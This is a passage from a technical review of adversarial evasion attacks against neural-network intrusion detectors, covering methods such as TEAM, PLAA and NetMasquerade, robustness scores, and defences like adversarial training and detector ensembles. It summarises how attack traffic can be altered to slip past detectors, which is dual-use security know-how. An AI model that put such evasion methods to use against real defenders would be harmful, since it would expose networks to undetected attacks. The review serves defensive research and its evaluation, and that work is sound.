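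Most of the remaining 20% may be port scans against a firewalled machine. These scans make up 6.90% of all flows in CIC-IDS-2017, or 27% of the attack flows, and the detector still caught at least 66% of them, which is 18% of all attack flows. If the 80% figure describes this dataset with its original mix of traffic, the caught scans account for nearly all the failed evasions. They are probably hard to disguise because a blocked scan produces a very short flow, with few packets to alter and no gap before the first one.

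Hartl and colleagues expected SQL injection, which hides database commands in web requests, to be easy to disguise because it resembles ordinary web traffic, and it was. More worryingly, small changes also hid SlowHTTPTest, which ties up a web server with very slow requests and which the detector caught easily when it was unaltered. High recall on an attack therefore doesn't mean that the attack is hard to move below the detection threshold.

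### The Adversarial Robustness Score

Hartl and colleagues propose the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS) to measure this. For each attack sample, they record the distance between the original and its successful disguise, or infinity if the search found none. The ARS is the average distance for the half of the samples that are easiest to disguise:

```
ARS = (sum of the ⌈N/2⌉ smallest distances) / ⌈N/2⌉
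```

N is the number of samples, and the brackets mean "round up". Suppose five attack flows have distances of 1, 2, 4, 9 and ∞. Half of five rounds up to three, so the ARS is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33. If the distances are 1, 2, ∞, ∞ and ∞, the three smallest include an infinite one, so the ARS is ∞.

A higher score means a more robust detector. Averaging all the distances would give infinity if even one sample could not evade the detector. The median avoids that problem but doesn't reflect how easily the easiest samples evade detection. Distances of 0.1, 0.1, 4, 9 and ∞ have the same median, 4, as distances of 3.9, 3.9, 4, 9 and ∞, but the ARS is 1.4 for the first set and 3.93 for the second.

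However, the score has an abrupt cut-off at 50%. In the second example above, the attacker can disguise two flows out of five with small changes, and the detector still gets a perfect score. A detector with an infinite ARS can still miss 499 attacks out of 1,000. Hartl and colleagues admit that the 50% mark is arbitrary and suggest also reporting the share of samples disguised when the ARS is infinite.

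The procedure starts with a small κ and raises it until at least half of the samples are disguised and no undisguised sample lies closer than those. If it fails after a fixed number of rounds, such as 100, the score becomes infinite, but this doesn't prove that no disguise exists. A better search could only lower the score. The distances are in standardised units, so the same extra delay in milliseconds can count for more in one dataset than in another.

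Other researchers fix the size of the change and report how many attacks the detector still catches, so the result depends heavily on the chosen size. Zaro allowed each alterable flow feature to change by up to a set amount on a logarithmic scale. Under the most effective attack, a convolutional network still detected 90.9% of attack flows when a typical feature could change by a factor of about 1.9, and 18.7% when the factor was about 5. Zaro considers the larger change a stress test, not a realistic attack. The ARS doesn't require choosing a size, but someone still has to decide whether a distance of 2.33 would make the attack impractical.

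### Important features and sensitive features

The attacker can hide most attacks by altering packet length and the gap between packets, even though both features hardly matter by one common measure, the drop in accuracy when a feature is removed. In the version of the detector that can handle missing inputs, removing packet length lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and removing the gap between packets has no measurable effect.

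The explanation is that features are redundant, so when one is missing, the network can often get the same information from another. Hartl and colleagues measured this by dividing the accuracy lost when two features are missing together by the sum of the losses when each is missing alone. For the protocol and the RST flag, the ratio was 8.5, so losing both was much worse than losing either. Only TCP has RST flags, so the network can infer the protocol from the flag, but only needs to when the protocol itself is missing.

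Falsifying a feature differs from removing it, because the false value still influences the network's verdict. Hartl and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's importance, which is how much accuracy depends on having it, from its sensitivity, which is how much altering it can change the verdict.

A common way to measure feature importance does not separate the two. It replaces a feature with random values from elsewhere in the dataset and measures how much accuracy falls. Replacing packet length lowers accuracy by 16.5 points, replacing the gap lowers it by 2.4, and replacing the protocol lowers it by 20.7, although the network can do almost as well without any of them. Random replacement also creates combinations that never occur in real traffic and were absent from the network's training data.

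Hartl and colleagues measure sensitivity by mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the network's verdict. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The protocol has high mutual information with the verdict, even though a network can reach almost the same accuracy without it. However, they calculate mutual information from ordinary test traffic, so it may not reflect how the network responds to values that rarely occur there but that an attacker can send.

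### Why the first packets matter most

Hartl and colleagues tested when a change has the most effect by running the network normally up to a given packet, changing one feature of that packet, and recording the average change in the score. Mostly, only changes to the first few packets could influence the verdict, and changes to later packets did not affect the network's confidence.

This fits how an LSTM works. After a few packets, its memory already holds strong evidence of an attack, and one more packet adds little. An attacker therefore has the most reason to disguise the early packets, which are also the ones a defender would most like to act on.

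The same experiment also tested Slowloris, an attack that holds many web connections open by sending data very slowly. Surprisingly, longer gaps made its packets look more like an attack on average. The simulated attacker can only lengthen gaps, which tends to make detection easier. A successful disguise would have to rely on packet length, or on combinations of changes that the averages don't show. Hartl and colleagues found that the disguises for some attacks differed from what the averages would suggest.

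### Attacking through the memory

This detector's memory covers a single flow, so altering one flow does not affect how the network classifies the next. In a detector whose memory spans several flows, an altered flow can also affect the classification of later ones.

*TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests evasion on three kinds of recurrent network: a plain one without gates, an LSTM, and a GRU, which is a simpler gated design. Each network reads windows of eight malicious flows, with one row of summary features per flow. The evasion method alters the first six flows and leaves the last two unchanged.

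A toy calculation shows why this could work. Suppose one entry of an LSTM's cell state is negative when the evidence points to benign traffic and positive when it points to an attack. Six disguised flows have brought the entry to −1, and two undisguised attack flows remain in the window. If the forget gate is 0.9 and each undisguised attack flow adds 0.2, the entry rises to −0.70 and then −0.43, so it is still negative when the window ends. Turning it positive would take two more undisguised attack flows, which would bring it to −0.19 and then 0.03.

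TEAM rewrites flows with an autoencoder, here a network that takes in a row of features and outputs a modified version. The attacker doesn't know the real detector's weights, so the autoencoder is trained to fool a substitute. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is low when the substitute misclassifies the six rewritten flows as normal, and the second is low when it misclassifies the next two flows, which are unaltered, as normal. The autoencoder therefore learns to disguise the first six flows so that the next two also escape detection.

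The substitute learns from half of the training data and the real detector from all of it, so the two may retain different amounts of information from earlier flows. To compensate, Liu, Ye and colleagues use what they call time dilation, which multiplies the substitute's weights on the previous hidden state by a constant, hn. The forget gate, for example, becomes

```
f = σ(W₁x + hn · U₁h′)
```

If the current flow contributes 0.3 and the previous hidden state 0.5, the gate is σ(0.8) = 0.69. Setting hn = 2 doubles the hidden state's contribution, which raises the gate to σ(1.3) = 0.79, so the network keeps more of its previous cell state. The aim is to bring the substitute's weights closer to the real detector's.

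The theory behind time dilation is weak. The constant is present both when the substitute learns and when the attack runs, so an ordinary network could compute the same thing by learning larger weights. Time dilation can therefore help only by changing which weights the training reaches, and whether it does so has to be tested. In some cases it made a large difference. With LSTMs as both substitute and target, the attack hid 65.2% of denial-of-service flows in CIC-IDS-2017 without time dilation and 99.94% with it. For port scans, the figures were 98.25% and 99.93%.

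The next table shows the share of attack flows in CIC-IDS-2017 that the target LSTM classified as normal before and after alteration. The substitute was again an LSTM. Liu, Ye and colleagues call this a white-box attack because the two networks are of the same type, although the attacker doesn't have the target's weights.

| Attack type | Unaltered | Carlini-Wagner | TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 9.41% | 97.21% | 99.94% |
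| Distributed denial of service | 0.58% | 99.68% | 99.84% |
| Port scan | 2.06% | 99.90% | 99.93% |
| Password guessing | 57.38% | 97.01% | 99.82% |
| Web attack | 61.35% | 97.22% | 100% |
| Infiltration and botnet | 63.08% | 94.19% | 100% |

The detector already missed more than half of the attacks in the last three rows, so much of TEAM's success there did not depend on altering the traffic. In the first three rows, TEAM made a working detector useless, but so did the much older Carlini-Wagner method. TEAM had a clearer advantage against the plain recurrent network, where it hid all port scans and Carlini-Wagner hid 34%. It also did much better than Carlini-Wagner on NSL-KDD, an older dataset, where it hid all denial-of-service flows from the LSTM, compared with 37%.

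The more novel claim is about the two unaltered flows at the end of each window. In the next table, "Before" means that the six preceding attack flows were also unaltered.

| Attack type | 7th flow missed, before | 7th flow missed, after | 8th flow missed, before | 8th flow missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.62% | 92.67% | 95.11% | 95.76% |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.09% | 83.97% | 0.09% | 61.99% |
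| Port scan | 4.35% | 88.99% | 4.17% | 97.03% |
| Password guessing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web attack | 94.44% | 100% | 94.44% | 100% |
| Infiltration and botnet | 86.04% | 100% | 93.02% | 100% |

The effect is large and clear for port scans and distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood the victim at once. The other four rows show very little, because the detector was already missing most of these flows. The web attack sample also seems tiny. All of its percentages, including those for the other networks, are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 test windows, so the rise from 94.44% to 100% would be two windows.

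The denial-of-service row is hard to reconcile with the previous table, because the LSTM misses 9.41% of unaltered flows in one table and about 95% in the other. Liu, Ye and colleagues explain the high rate by saying that such floods depend strongly on earlier flows, which can push later ones across the boundary. But the sixth flow in a window also has five flows before it, so memory alone seems unlikely to explain such a sharp jump at the seventh.

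The effect on the LSTM was weaker on NSL-KDD. In seventh position, the share of denial-of-service flows it missed rose from 22% to 50%, and the share of missed probes, which include port scans, rose from 26% to 42%. The share fell slightly for a category of break-in attempts that the detector already missed 95% of the time. When port scans in CIC-IDS-2017 were altered, the share of following flows that the plain recurrent network missed rose only from 2.3% to 2.7%. A plausible reason is that this network carries less information forward than a gated network does.

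The experiment also doesn't compare the altered flows with genuinely benign ones. If six benign flows hid the next two attack flows equally well, the attacker could just browse normally before the attack and wouldn't need adversarial examples. The attacker's flows also have to land in the same window. A network with 10 million flows a day averages about 116 per second, so a detector that filled its windows in order of arrival would mix the attacker's flows with everyone else's. The attack is more plausible against a detector that groups flows by sender.

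### Features that no packets could produce

TEAM alters rows of summary features but does not build the packets they summarize. To keep each attack working, Liu, Ye and colleagues let the autoencoder change only "non-functional" features, which they consider irrelevant to that type of attack and argue need few further constraints.

Some features that are irrelevant to an attack's purpose still cannot be changed on their own. For port scans, the autoencoder is allowed to change both the standard deviation and the variance of the packet lengths. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is 10, the variance must be 100, but the training objective does not enforce this. For denial of service, the autoencoder is allowed to change the statistics on active and idle periods but not the gaps between packets, from which those statistics are computed. A detector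 that computes its own features from packets will never receive feature values that contradict each other in these ways.

To measure how common this problem is, Zaro checked the test flows against eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered flow satisfied all eight. After alteration, between 74% and 93% of flows broke at least one identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the method and the size of the change.

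Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The attacks were barely weaker. Under the largest changes, the convolutional network's detection rate rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, which was not statistically significant. So the attacks don't seem to depend on the inconsistencies, at least against the networks and tree ensembles that Zaro tested, none of which was recurrent. Even when a row's features are arithmetically consistent, there may be no sequence of packets that would produce it.

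The attack by Hartl and colleagues is much closer to real traffic because it alters the lengths of individual packets and the gaps between them. But they altered recorded flows and did not send the altered versions. In a live exchange, a longer or later request might change how the victim replies, while the recorded replies stay the same.

An attack can fail when its altered data is converted back into packets. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA, an attack framework that turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image, with one row of bits per packet. PANDA then alters the bits that encode the gaps between packets. The altered images clearly shifted the detector's score, but when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as ordinary packet recordings and read them back, the scores returned almost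 to their original values.

A recording stores times in whole microseconds, and they can't go backwards, so converting the altered data into a recording removed much of the change to the timing. PANDA can also change a bit from 0 to 0.5, a value that a packet can't store. The detector in this study was an autoencoder that flags traffic it can't reconstruct well, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an LSTM. It does show that an attack that succeeds on numbers in memory can fail once those numbers are converted into traffic.

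### Attacks built from packets

Several recent studies avoid impossible features by altering the packets and then computing the features from them with the detector's usual tools. In related work, *NetDiffuser* (2026) generates adversarial traffic while enforcing the constraints of the network domain.

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The program goes through an attack flow packet by packet, adjusting the header length, payload length, flags and gap between packets. After each packet, it recalculates the features of the whole flow. The reward rises as the detector's verdict moves towards benign, and falls if the flow's rate, headers or payloads stray far from the original.

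One of the six detectors they attacked was a CNN-LSTM that reads summary features. Its results are typical of the study:

| Attack type | Passed unaltered | Passed only after alteration | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 2.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Password guessing | 3.1% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Probe | 16.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% |

The evasion rate is the share of originally detected flows that get through after alteration. For slow denial of service, it is 92.1% divided by the 97.7% the detector had caught, or about 94.3%. This is a better measure than TEAM's success rate because it excludes attacks the detector would have missed anyway.

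It is less clear whether the altered attacks would still work. You and colleagues report how much each altered flow differs from the original. For password-guessing traffic altered to evade the CNN-LSTM, the flow's rate differed from the original by 76% on average, although they list a high rate as a requirement of that attack. They also let the program add flags to packets. Hartl and colleagues rule this out, as do Liu, Ye and colleagues, who point out that a misplaced FIN or RST can close or reset the connection.

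The strongest evidence that evasion still works with real packets comes from *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its system, NetMasquerade, sends altered traffic through a network card. The only feedback it needs is whether the detector blocked a flow, which it infers from whether the target replies. One model learns the patterns of packet sizes and gaps in benign traffic. A second chooses where to change a delay or insert a packet, and the first fills in values that would look ordinary at that point. NetMasquerade makes at most ten such changes per flow.

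One of the six target systems uses a recurrent network that reads basic packet features. The table shows the share of botnet flows that this system failed to detect. The comparison attack changes the same number of delays at random.

| Botnet | Random delays | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 11.63% | 98.17% |
| Zeus | under 1% | 98.94% |
| Storm | under 1% | 98.05% |
| Waledac | 32.99% | 96.87% |

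The low evasion rates for random delays suggest that the detector worked, at least on Zeus and Storm, and that noise alone isn't enough to evade it. Across all twelve attack types, NetMasquerade got 97.82% of flows past this detector. For two flooding attacks, which rely on bandwidth to be effective, Liu, Zhao and colleagues also checked that the alterations hardly changed the bandwidth distribution.

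The botnet results warrant caution for two reasons. The botnet recordings contained too little benign traffic, so the researchers added flows recorded on an internet backbone link in August 2023 to the detector's training data. NetMasquerade had learned the patterns of benign traffic from the same link's June traffic. The researchers say the two distributions are uncorrelated, but a real attacker would rarely have data that so closely matched what the defender considers normal. The attacks were also replayed from recordings, so no infected machine had to carry out its instructions through the altered traffic.

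The alarm threshold was the one with the best F1 score on validation data. A threshold set to keep false alarms very rare would probably be higher, and so easier to evade.

NetMasquerade must probe the detector before evading it. It typically needed between 1,000 and 2,000 trial flows, and sometimes more for spam against the recurrent network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues consider this number small compared with the roughly 500 flows per second that a single data-centre server handles, but an alert defender could still notice the probing.

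Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, describe an attack that doesn't require probing the detector. Many industrial detectors divide traffic into fixed time windows and compute features for each window. The attacker shifts some packets just far enough to cross a window boundary, keeping each shift within the flow's natural variation and leaving the packets' contents and order unchanged. Unlike the attacker of Hartl and colleagues, this one can also send packets earlier, although the researchers tested a version that only delays them. None of their three detectors was recurrent. The attack lowered detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect on the rest. An attack that queried the detector many times for each window succeeded more often.

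## What features, model design and training do for robustness

Most of the detectors in these attacks had no special protection. Their owners could have given the network fewer features that an attacker can alter, chosen a different kind of model, or trained it on disguised attacks.

### Removing the features an attacker can alter

Hartl and colleagues tried the most direct defence, which is to remove packet length and the time between packets from the neural network's input. One version removes both features for every packet, and the other removes them only for packets sent from the attacker to the victim.

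Both versions resisted evasion completely, except that botnets could still evade the one-directional version, because a botnet's owner controls both ends of the connection. This resistance follows from the set-up, since the simulated attacker may change only lengths and gaps, and a network that doesn't use them as input gives the same score before and after the change.

| Features dropped | Flow accuracy | Packet accuracy |
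|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Length and gap, attacker's packets only | 99.3% | 98% |
| Length and gap, all packets | 99.3% | 96.7% |

The error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, although Hartl and colleagues call the loss in flow accuracy small. (They elsewhere give the original accuracy as 99.65%, which makes the increase closer to a doubling.) The practical effect depends on which errors become more common, and accuracy alone doesn't show this. If all the extra errors were missed attacks, recall would fall by about 1.6 points, or 16 more missed attacks a day on the imagined network with 10 million daily flows. If they were all false alarms, the FPR would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%, adding about 50,000 false alarms a day.

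The per-packet error rate rises much more, from 0.9% to 3.3%, when the network loses packet length and timing in both directions. Hartl and colleagues infer that these features matter most in the first packets of a flow. Without the features, the network needs more packets to classify a flow, so the defender loses some of the early warning that justified using a recurrent network.

The attacker can also alter other things, because the reduced network still reads the ports, protocol, direction and nine TCP flags, and still processes one packet per step.

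- **Ports.** An attacker can often choose the source port, and a botnet's owner can choose the port on which the controller listens. Hartl and colleagues found that traffic to high destination ports generally looked like an attack to their network, so moving the controller to a low port might lower the score.
- **Flags.** Most flags are risky to change, but PSH, which asks the receiver to hand data to its program at once, is usually harmless. Replacing it with random values lowered the original network's accuracy by 5.6 points.
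- **The number of packets.** An attacker can split one message into two or insert extra packets, as NetMasquerade does. Each one gives the network another step.
- **The replies.** In the one-directional version, an attacker who requests a different web page changes the length of the victim's answer.

Nobody has tested the reduced detector against these changes. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) warn that selecting features creates a related problem, because an attacker can switch to attacks that don't affect the features the defender kept. Removing alterable features would also discard far more of the input in detectors that read summary rows, where Zaro counted about half of the features as alterable.

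### An LSTM, a "CNN" and a random forest

Some kinds of model may be harder to fool than others on the same features. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and a random forest on ACI-IoT-2023. This dataset has 1.2 million flows from Internet-connected devices, divided into benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack. They altered the test flows with FGSM and PGD, changing each standardised feature by at most ε standard deviations. The table gives accuracy over all twelve classes.

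| Attack | ε | LSTM | "CNN" | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 85.0% | 95.5% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 58.3% | 56.1% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 51.3% | 49.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 49.0% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 29.6% | 28.7% | 28.0% |

The LSTM does clearly worse than the CNN at the smallest change and slightly better at the two larger ones. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN for working systems because they consider its decline more predictable.

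Raj and colleagues in effect compare two feed-forward networks that differ in their gating, normalisation and dropout, rather than a convolutional network and a recurrent one. Their "CNN" has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. Their LSTM receives all 30 features as a single time step, so its forget gate, which they suggest might filter out adversarial noise, has no effect.

The forest collapsed even though it faced only transferred attacks, which Raj and colleagues had computed against the CNN. They blame the way decision trees split each feature at a sharp threshold, which is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the features include the time of each flow and an encoded flow identifier, from which a forest could learn when each staged attack took place. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would move a flow by 14 minutes, possibly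 into another attack's time slot. A real attacker can't edit the defender's flow identifiers, and can change the timestamp only by attacking at another time. Repeating the test without these two features would show how much they matter.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion here. Raj and colleagues altered benign flows as well as attacks, although an attacker has little reason to disguise other people's harmless traffic. A port scan mistaken for a flood also counts as an error, even though it would still raise an alarm. The forest does seem to have been evaded, because its scores under FGSM are almost the same as those of a program that labels every flow benign (26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 score of 0.114). For the LSTM, we can't tell from the accuracy how many attacks it missed.

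Raj and colleagues also report what they call a CLEVER score for each class. The original CLEVER method estimates the smallest change to an input that would make a given network misclassify it. Their formula instead averages the distances between 100 flows from one class. It doesn't involve a model, so it can't measure a model's robustness. A tight cluster of attack flows far from all benign traffic would get a low score, which is supposed to indicate weakness, even though those flows might be very hard to disguise.

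### Detectors that read real sequences

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) compared an LSTM with a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, on ToN-IoT, a dataset with normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. Each network received windows of five successive flows, so its memory of earlier flows could affect its output. Each had 64 recurrent units, and the layers after them were the same. Both networks were about 96% accurate on unaltered traffic.

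That figure is probably too high, because most test windows must share flows with training windows. Successive windows have four of their five flows in common, and Maseno and colleagues split the windows into training and test sets only after creating them.

Their results under attack are harder to use, because the paper's text and its table of results disagree:

| Attack | ε | LSTM, table | LSTM, text | GRU, table | GRU, text |
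|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 73.7% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 66.1% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.2% |

At intermediate attack strengths, the GRU is more accurate according to the table, but the LSTM is more accurate according to the text. At a strength of 0.10, where the table and text agree, the LSTM leads by 9 points under FGSM and trails by 2 under the stronger PGD. The results for individual attack types also conflict, with the LSTM's F1 score on altered denial-of-service traffic at 0.91 in one account and near zero in the other. These results give no reason to prefer either network.

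Longari and colleagues also found almost no difference between LSTMs and GRUs in their study of cars. They tested six detectors for the CAN bus, the shared line over which a car's control units exchange short messages. All six learn only from normal traffic. Four are predictors, which read 39 messages, forecast the next one and raise an alarm if the real message is too different. CANdito, an LSTM autoencoder, compresses and rebuilds a window of 40 messages and measures the reconstruction error. The last is a small feed-forward autoencoder that handles one message at a time.

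The table gives the average share of attack messages detected. The first column averages the published results for seven unaltered attacks, and the other columns also average over three search methods.

| Detector | Unaltered | Attacker knows the model | Attacker has only its training data | Attacker has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward autoencoder | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| Short LSTM predictor | 71% | 47% | 64% | 64% |
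| Long LSTM predictor | 69% | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| Short GRU predictor | 71% | 49% | 64% | 64% |
| Long GRU predictor | 71% | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| CANdito | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |

The network's task seems to matter much more than whether it uses LSTM or GRU units. Longari and colleagues found that evasion often worked by moving a forged signal towards the last message received, which helps against a predictor that relies heavily on recent messages. They did not see this with CANdito. They also found that some successful evasions brought the signal so close to its normal value that the attack no longer had any effect.

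But part of CANdito's advantage probably comes from a weak search. An attacker who knows a detector completely should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Yet when the attack forged gear readings, the search using CANdito's own gradients hid none of them, while messages crafted against the feed-forward autoencoder cut CANdito's detection rate from 100% to 14%. This result conflicts with the paper's text, which describes CANdito as the one detector that no substitute model evaded on this dataset. Messages that could evade CANdito therefore existed, but the search against it failed to find them. A weak search can make any defence look more robust than it is if researchers test it with only one kind of attack.

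### Training on disguised attacks

Adversarial training leaves the features and the network as they are and changes the training data. In mathematical form, the defender looks for weights w that minimise the average of

```
max L(w, X + δ, y)
 δ
```

where X is a training flow, y its correct label, L the loss, and δ any change that the rules allow. The inner maximisation finds the worst disguise for the current network, and the outer minimisation teaches the network to recognise it. In practice this is a loop:

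1. Train the network on ordinary traffic.
2. Disguise the attack flows in the training set, using the current weights.
3. Add the disguised flows to the training set with the label "attack".
4. Retrain the network, update the disguises against the new weights, and repeat.

Hartl and colleagues added one disguised copy of every attack flow. They made the copies with the Carlini-Wagner method, which always produces the same result from the same starting point, so further copies would have been duplicates. They spent as many computing steps on improving the copies as on training the network. Each copy got one update of ten gradient descent steps every ten epochs (passes through the training data), or about five updates over 50 epochs.

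The Adversarial Robustness Score measures how much an attacker must alter the easiest half of the attack flows. On UNSW-NB15, it rose gradually for several attack types. On both datasets, after a few epochs, the search could no longer disguise a significant number of flows for most attack types. Accuracy on ordinary traffic had barely changed after all 50 epochs. This approach looks much better than feature removal because the detector keeps all its inputs.

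### The price in false alarms

Recall rose after adversarial training, and precision fell slightly. Hartl and colleagues expected this, because the training data now contained a larger share of attacks. Adding a copy of each attack flow raises that share from 25% to 40% on CIC-IDS-2017 and from 3.6% to 6.9% on UNSW-NB15.

If the copies were exact duplicates, every attack would count twice, which would double the odds that the network assigns to "attack". A flow that used to score 33% (odds of 1 to 2) would now score 50% (odds of 1 to 1). Keeping the alarm threshold at 50% would then have the same effect as lowering the old network's threshold to 33%. The disguised copies differ from the originals, so this calculation is approximate, but it suggests that some of the higher recall comes from effectively lowering the threshold.

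A slight fall in precision can mean many more false alarms. Hartl and colleagues don't quantify the fall, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose precision on CIC-IDS-2017 falls from 99.7% to 99.4%, while recall rises from 99.1% to 99.5%. The FPR, calculated with the formula for recovering it from published tables, doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. On the imagined network, the detector would raise 10,000 more false alarms and catch four more attacks a day.

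Youden's J also rose in the experiment, but it doesn't show this trade-off because it weights recall and the FPR equally. On the imagined network, one percentage point of recall is 10 attacks a day, while one percentage point of FPR is 100,000 false alarms a day.

Disguised attacks are also designed to resemble benign traffic more closely than the originals do, so training a network to flag them may shift its decision boundary and make it flag some benign traffic too. Longari and colleagues raise this concern about intrusion detection in cars, where they think the extra false alarms could make a detector practically unusable.

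A fair comparison would set each network's threshold for the same low FPR and then measure how many ordinary and disguised attacks each one detects. Hartl and colleagues did not do this, so their result does not show whether adversarial training helps a defender who can tolerate only a 0.01% FPR.

### Would another attack get through?

Hartl and colleagues hardened their detector with adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack and report its robustness only against that attack. They give no results for FGSM or PGD on the hardened network, although they had both available. The omission matters less for FGSM, which was the weakest of the three. A more useful test would use different kinds of attack, such as inserting packets or transferring adversarial examples computed on another network.

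The hardened network could fail such a test for two reasons. It may have learned to recognise the particular adversarial examples that Carlini-Wagner produces. Or training may have made its gradients uninformative, so that the search misses adversarial examples that still exist, as apparently happened with CANdito. Either would raise the ARS without making the detector much harder to evade.

Earlier work has the same gap. Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, hardened a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. They used five attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps) and DeepFool (which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and takes the shortest step across it until the input is misclassified).

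Before hardening, all the networks were 96% or 97% accurate. On UNSW-NB15, four of the attacks cut the LSTM's accuracy by about half, and DeepFool cut it by almost 85%. On NSL-KDD, Carlini-Wagner cut it by 90%. Retraining substantially improved accuracy under attack for all three kinds of network, but it helped the LSTM less against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on UNSW-NB15.

Abou Khamis and Matrawy trained 30 hardened models, one for each combination of three networks, two datasets and five attacks. They tested each model on new samples from the attack it had trained on, and left tests against several attacks to future work. They therefore tested only 30 of the 150 possible pairs of hardened model and attack, and a hardened model should do best on those 30.

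Each of their networks also uses only five features. One is a true-or-false value for whether the user logged in as a guest, so a gradient attack that changes it by a fraction produces a value no real connection could have. Hartl and colleagues, by contrast, trained on adversarial examples that obey rules about packets.

More recent evidence on generalisation is discouraging, though it comes from different models. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, trained a group of classifiers on PGD samples and tested it on a wider range of attacks. It was 0.6 points less accurate than the same kind of group without adversarial training. They found that this training gave little protection against attacks that change the overall statistics of traffic, such as those that imitate the profile of benign flows.

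### Combining different classifiers

An attacker might find it harder to fool several dissimilar models at once than to fool one. Raj and colleagues suggest combining their LSTM and "CNN" because the LSTM did better on benign traffic under the strongest attack and the CNN did better on two kinds of scan. They did not test the combination.

In the results from cars, such diversity protected against some attacks but not others. When DeepFool altered random forged messages to evade the short LSTM predictor, that predictor's detection rate fell from 89% to 29%. The same messages cut the short GRU predictor's rate from 90% to 63% and CANdito's from 98% to 87%. An LSTM and a GRU doing the same task therefore share many weaknesses, and a model with a different task adds more protection. However, the gear-spoofing messages that defeated CANdito cut all six detectors' rates to between 14% and 17%.

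The rule for combining detectors' outputs also affects robustness. If any one of six detectors can trigger an alarm, an attacker has to evade all six, but the false alarms add up, so six detectors with an FPR of 0.1% each could have a combined FPR of up to 0.6%. Requiring a majority produces fewer false alarms but means the attacker only has to evade three.

Olukola and Rahimi's AMDS system runs six classifiers, ranging from decision trees to a neural network, and computes three signals for each flow: how uncertain the combined prediction is, how much the classifiers disagree, and how far the flow lies from ordinary benign traffic. The weighted sum of these signals is the flow's suspicion score. If the flow lies far from benign traffic, AMDS treats it as an attack on the traffic's overall statistics; otherwise, it treats it as a gradient attack. It then recalculates the score with weights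 suited to that attack type and relies more on the classifiers that perform best against it.

Olukola and Rahimi measure detection by the AUC, the chance that a random altered flow scores higher than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The individual signals had AUCs between 0.138 and 0.549, which they take as evidence that no single signal is good enough. But the signal with an AUC of 0.138 is informative, because altered flows usually score lower on it and reversing it would give 0.862. Their full two-stage system reached 0.942 and was 4.5 points more accurate than the adversarially trained group.

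The threshold flags 10% of unaltered flows, which is a million flows a day on the imagined network. The high AUC doesn't guarantee that a stricter threshold would work, because it averages over all thresholds. A detector could have an AUC of 0.942 and still catch no altered flows until its FPR reached 5.8%.

Olukola and Rahimi also tried two attacks on AMDS that used full knowledge of its design, and only 4.2% of those attempts succeeded. They say that this is no formal guarantee. They also set the system's weights using six of the seven ordinary attack types on which they report results, so an unfamiliar attack could succeed more often.

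Maseno and colleagues propose a different way to check a model's classifications. They use a method called SHAP to compute how much each feature contributed to a classification, then look for sudden changes in those contributions. On 2,000 samples, their check for the LSTM caught 72% of the manipulations, with a 15% false alarm rate. A larger problem than the false alarms is that the check compares the feature contributions for an altered flow with those for the original flow, which a defender never has.

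### Proving that no disguise exists

All these tests can only show that a particular search failed to find a change that alters the verdict. Certification is an attempt to prove that no such change exists within a stated limit. Raj and colleagues name two certification methods, interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing, as future work.

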